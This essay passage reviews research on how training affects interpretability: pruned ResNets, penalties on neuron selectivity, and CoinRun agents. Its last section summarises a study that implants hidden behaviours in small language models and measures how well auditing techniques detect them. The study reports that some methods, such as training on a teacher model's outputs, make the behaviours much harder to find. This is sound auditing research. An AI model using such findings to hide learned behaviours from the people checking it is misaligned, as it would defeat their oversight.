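Pruning removes weights that a trained network doesn't seem to need. This could make the network easier to interpret by removing clutter, or harder to interpret by forcing it to pack its concepts more tightly. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested both ideas on ResNet-50. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. After eight rounds, $0.8^8 = 16.8\%$ of the weights remained, but the number of neurons was unchanged.

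Until that point, the network stayed as accurate as the original and kept about as many interpretable units among the 2,048 examined. After that, both accuracy and interpretability declined. All three networks trained from different random starts followed this pattern. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts.

Over the first eight rounds, pruning cut the number of weights sixfold while accuracy and architecture stayed the same, so the models are well matched for comparison. Interpretability did not improve. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that weight-sparse transformers have smaller circuits, because *Network Dissection* does not measure the connections between units, and Gao and colleagues left far fewer weights in their models.

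Individual units can also change while the count stays stable. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before. So only about 56% of the original detectors still detected their original concept.

We can't tell from the later rounds why accuracy and interpretability fell together. Losing object detectors may have made the network less accurate, or removing weights may have reduced accuracy and interpretability separately.

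### Training neurons to be more or less selective

To test whether networks need neurons that specialise, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the neurons' selectivity directly. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the others. (They also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. They then subtracted $\alpha$ times the average selectivity from the training loss, so a positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units and a negative one penalises them.

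Their main experiment used a small ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 seeds per setting:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value of $\alpha$ tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy was only about 25%. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on accuracy in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10.

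Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity, in case the penalty had only rotated the axes, as in the batch normalisation example. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than rotate the axes.

The researchers varied only $\alpha$, so the added term must have caused the differences between the networks. A correlation between higher accuracy and less selective neurons could instead be due to a confounder such as batch normalisation. Earlier studies had mostly removed selective neurons from trained networks, with conflicting results. Removing a neuron shows only how well a network performs without something it learned to rely on, and the effect may be small if other neurons compute the same thing.

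The added term could still have affected accuracy through something other than selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two possibilities, units that never activate and units that are inactive on most images, but there may be others.

Class selectivity is also only loosely related to interpretability. A neuron that detects blue would be active on many classes and get a low score, although it is easy to understand. The result shows that rewarding class selectivity in training should be expected to make a network less accurate, but it doesn't show that understandable neurons are bad for accuracy.

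### Training a game-playing agent on more levels

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues varied the training data and measured the effect on both capability and interpretability. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could give an agent anywhere from 100 to 100,000 of them. They trained two agents for each number of levels and tested them on new levels.

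Two researchers independently judged eight features from each agent. They considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its influence on the agent's estimate of success made sense. These are averages over both agents and both judges:

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
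| 300 | 99.8% | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents were nearly perfect on the levels they had trained on, so matching them on training performance would hide the capability gap. Agents that did better on new levels generally had more interpretable features. A weak ordinary agent would therefore be an easy baseline to beat on interpretability, unlike in cases where weaker models look more interpretable.

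Hilton and colleagues propose that varied training data leads to interpretable features because it forces the agent to learn things that generalise. Because the researchers set the number of training levels, their experiment is good evidence that this number affects both generalisation and interpretability. But it doesn't show that more levels improve interpretability by improving generalisation. Success on new levels rose by 11 points between 100 and 1,000 training levels with no gain in interpretability, then by only 1.3 points between 10,000 and 30,000 while interpretability rose by 17. A better test would improve generalisation in some other way while keeping the number of levels fixed.

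The judgements were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges weren't shown how many levels each agent was trained on, but they could sometimes guess. They also stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative".

The scoring may also have produced some of the trend. Judges marked a feature down if it gave weight to background objects, because these shouldn't matter in the game. But an agent that has memorised 100 levels may use the background to work out how far it has got, so a judge could fully understand such a feature and still have to give it a low score.

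### One implanted behaviour, seven training methods

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied how training affects a different kind of interpretability, which is how easily someone can discover a behaviour a language model has learned. They used "model organisms", models that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour to test methods for finding it. The three behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

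They implanted each behaviour in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two small open models, using seven methods. Six of these trained a finished model further, on one of three kinds of data, with or without an equal amount of unrelated text:

- example conversations that show the behaviour
- documents, such as news articles, that mention it indirectly
- pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it (direct preference optimisation, or DPO)

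The seventh, integrated DPO, added the behaviour to the data for a stage of OLMo's original training, which is closer to how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident.

A stronger behaviour is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues tried to make the behaviour equally strong across training methods. They measured how often each model showed it on 435 relevant prompts, and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the methods gave similar rates. Nearly all the models' rates were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. They also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared on unrelated prompts, and excluded models whose ordinary outputs revealed it.

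A margin of 6 points is wide for the rarer behaviours. OLMo favoured Italian food in 3.0% of responses before training and in 9.2% to 14.5% afterwards, depending on the method, so the largest increase was almost twice the smallest.

The researchers then tried to find the behaviours with four techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | A language model answers questions about another model's activations | Share of attempts that identify the behaviour |
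| Steering | Researchers amplify the change that training made to the activations, and a language model guesses the behaviour from the outputs | A judge's rating from 1 to 5 |
| Logit lens | The output matrix converts activations into tokens | Total probability of tokens related to the behaviour |
| Jacobian lens | The same, with a correction for differences between layers | The same |

Scores varied widely between training methods even though the behaviours were similarly strong. Integrated DPO scored lowest or second lowest on activation oracles and steering for essentially every behaviour and base model. Otherwise, the ranking of methods changed with the behaviour and the technique. Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to find in two and easier to find in two, and it made little difference in the other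 four.

Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking too. OLMo and Gemma gave similar rankings for Italian food but quite different rankings for cake baking. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers tested this only on the cake-baking models, where the behaviour was already hard to find.

Behaviours were hardest to detect in models that had learned them from another model's outputs. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 of these "student" models, always using a different base model from the teacher's. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% on the directly trained models. For students whose teachers had learned the behaviour through DPO, the figure was 5.6%.

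The researchers tuned training so that the behaviour was roughly equally strong in each model, but they did not match the models on general capability, such as by loss or benchmark scores. They did check that a sample of outputs was coherent. Models with the same base probably have similar capability after such limited training, and comparing their losses on ordinary text would be an easy way to check.

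How much training changed the rest of the model may matter more. In the main results, all four techniques compared the trained model with the one it started from, so the implanted behaviour should stand out if training changed little else. Integrated DPO also taught the model everything else in that stage of training, which may have obscured the behaviour. When the researchers used activation oracles without the comparison, the Italian-food models scored about the same whichever method had trained them.
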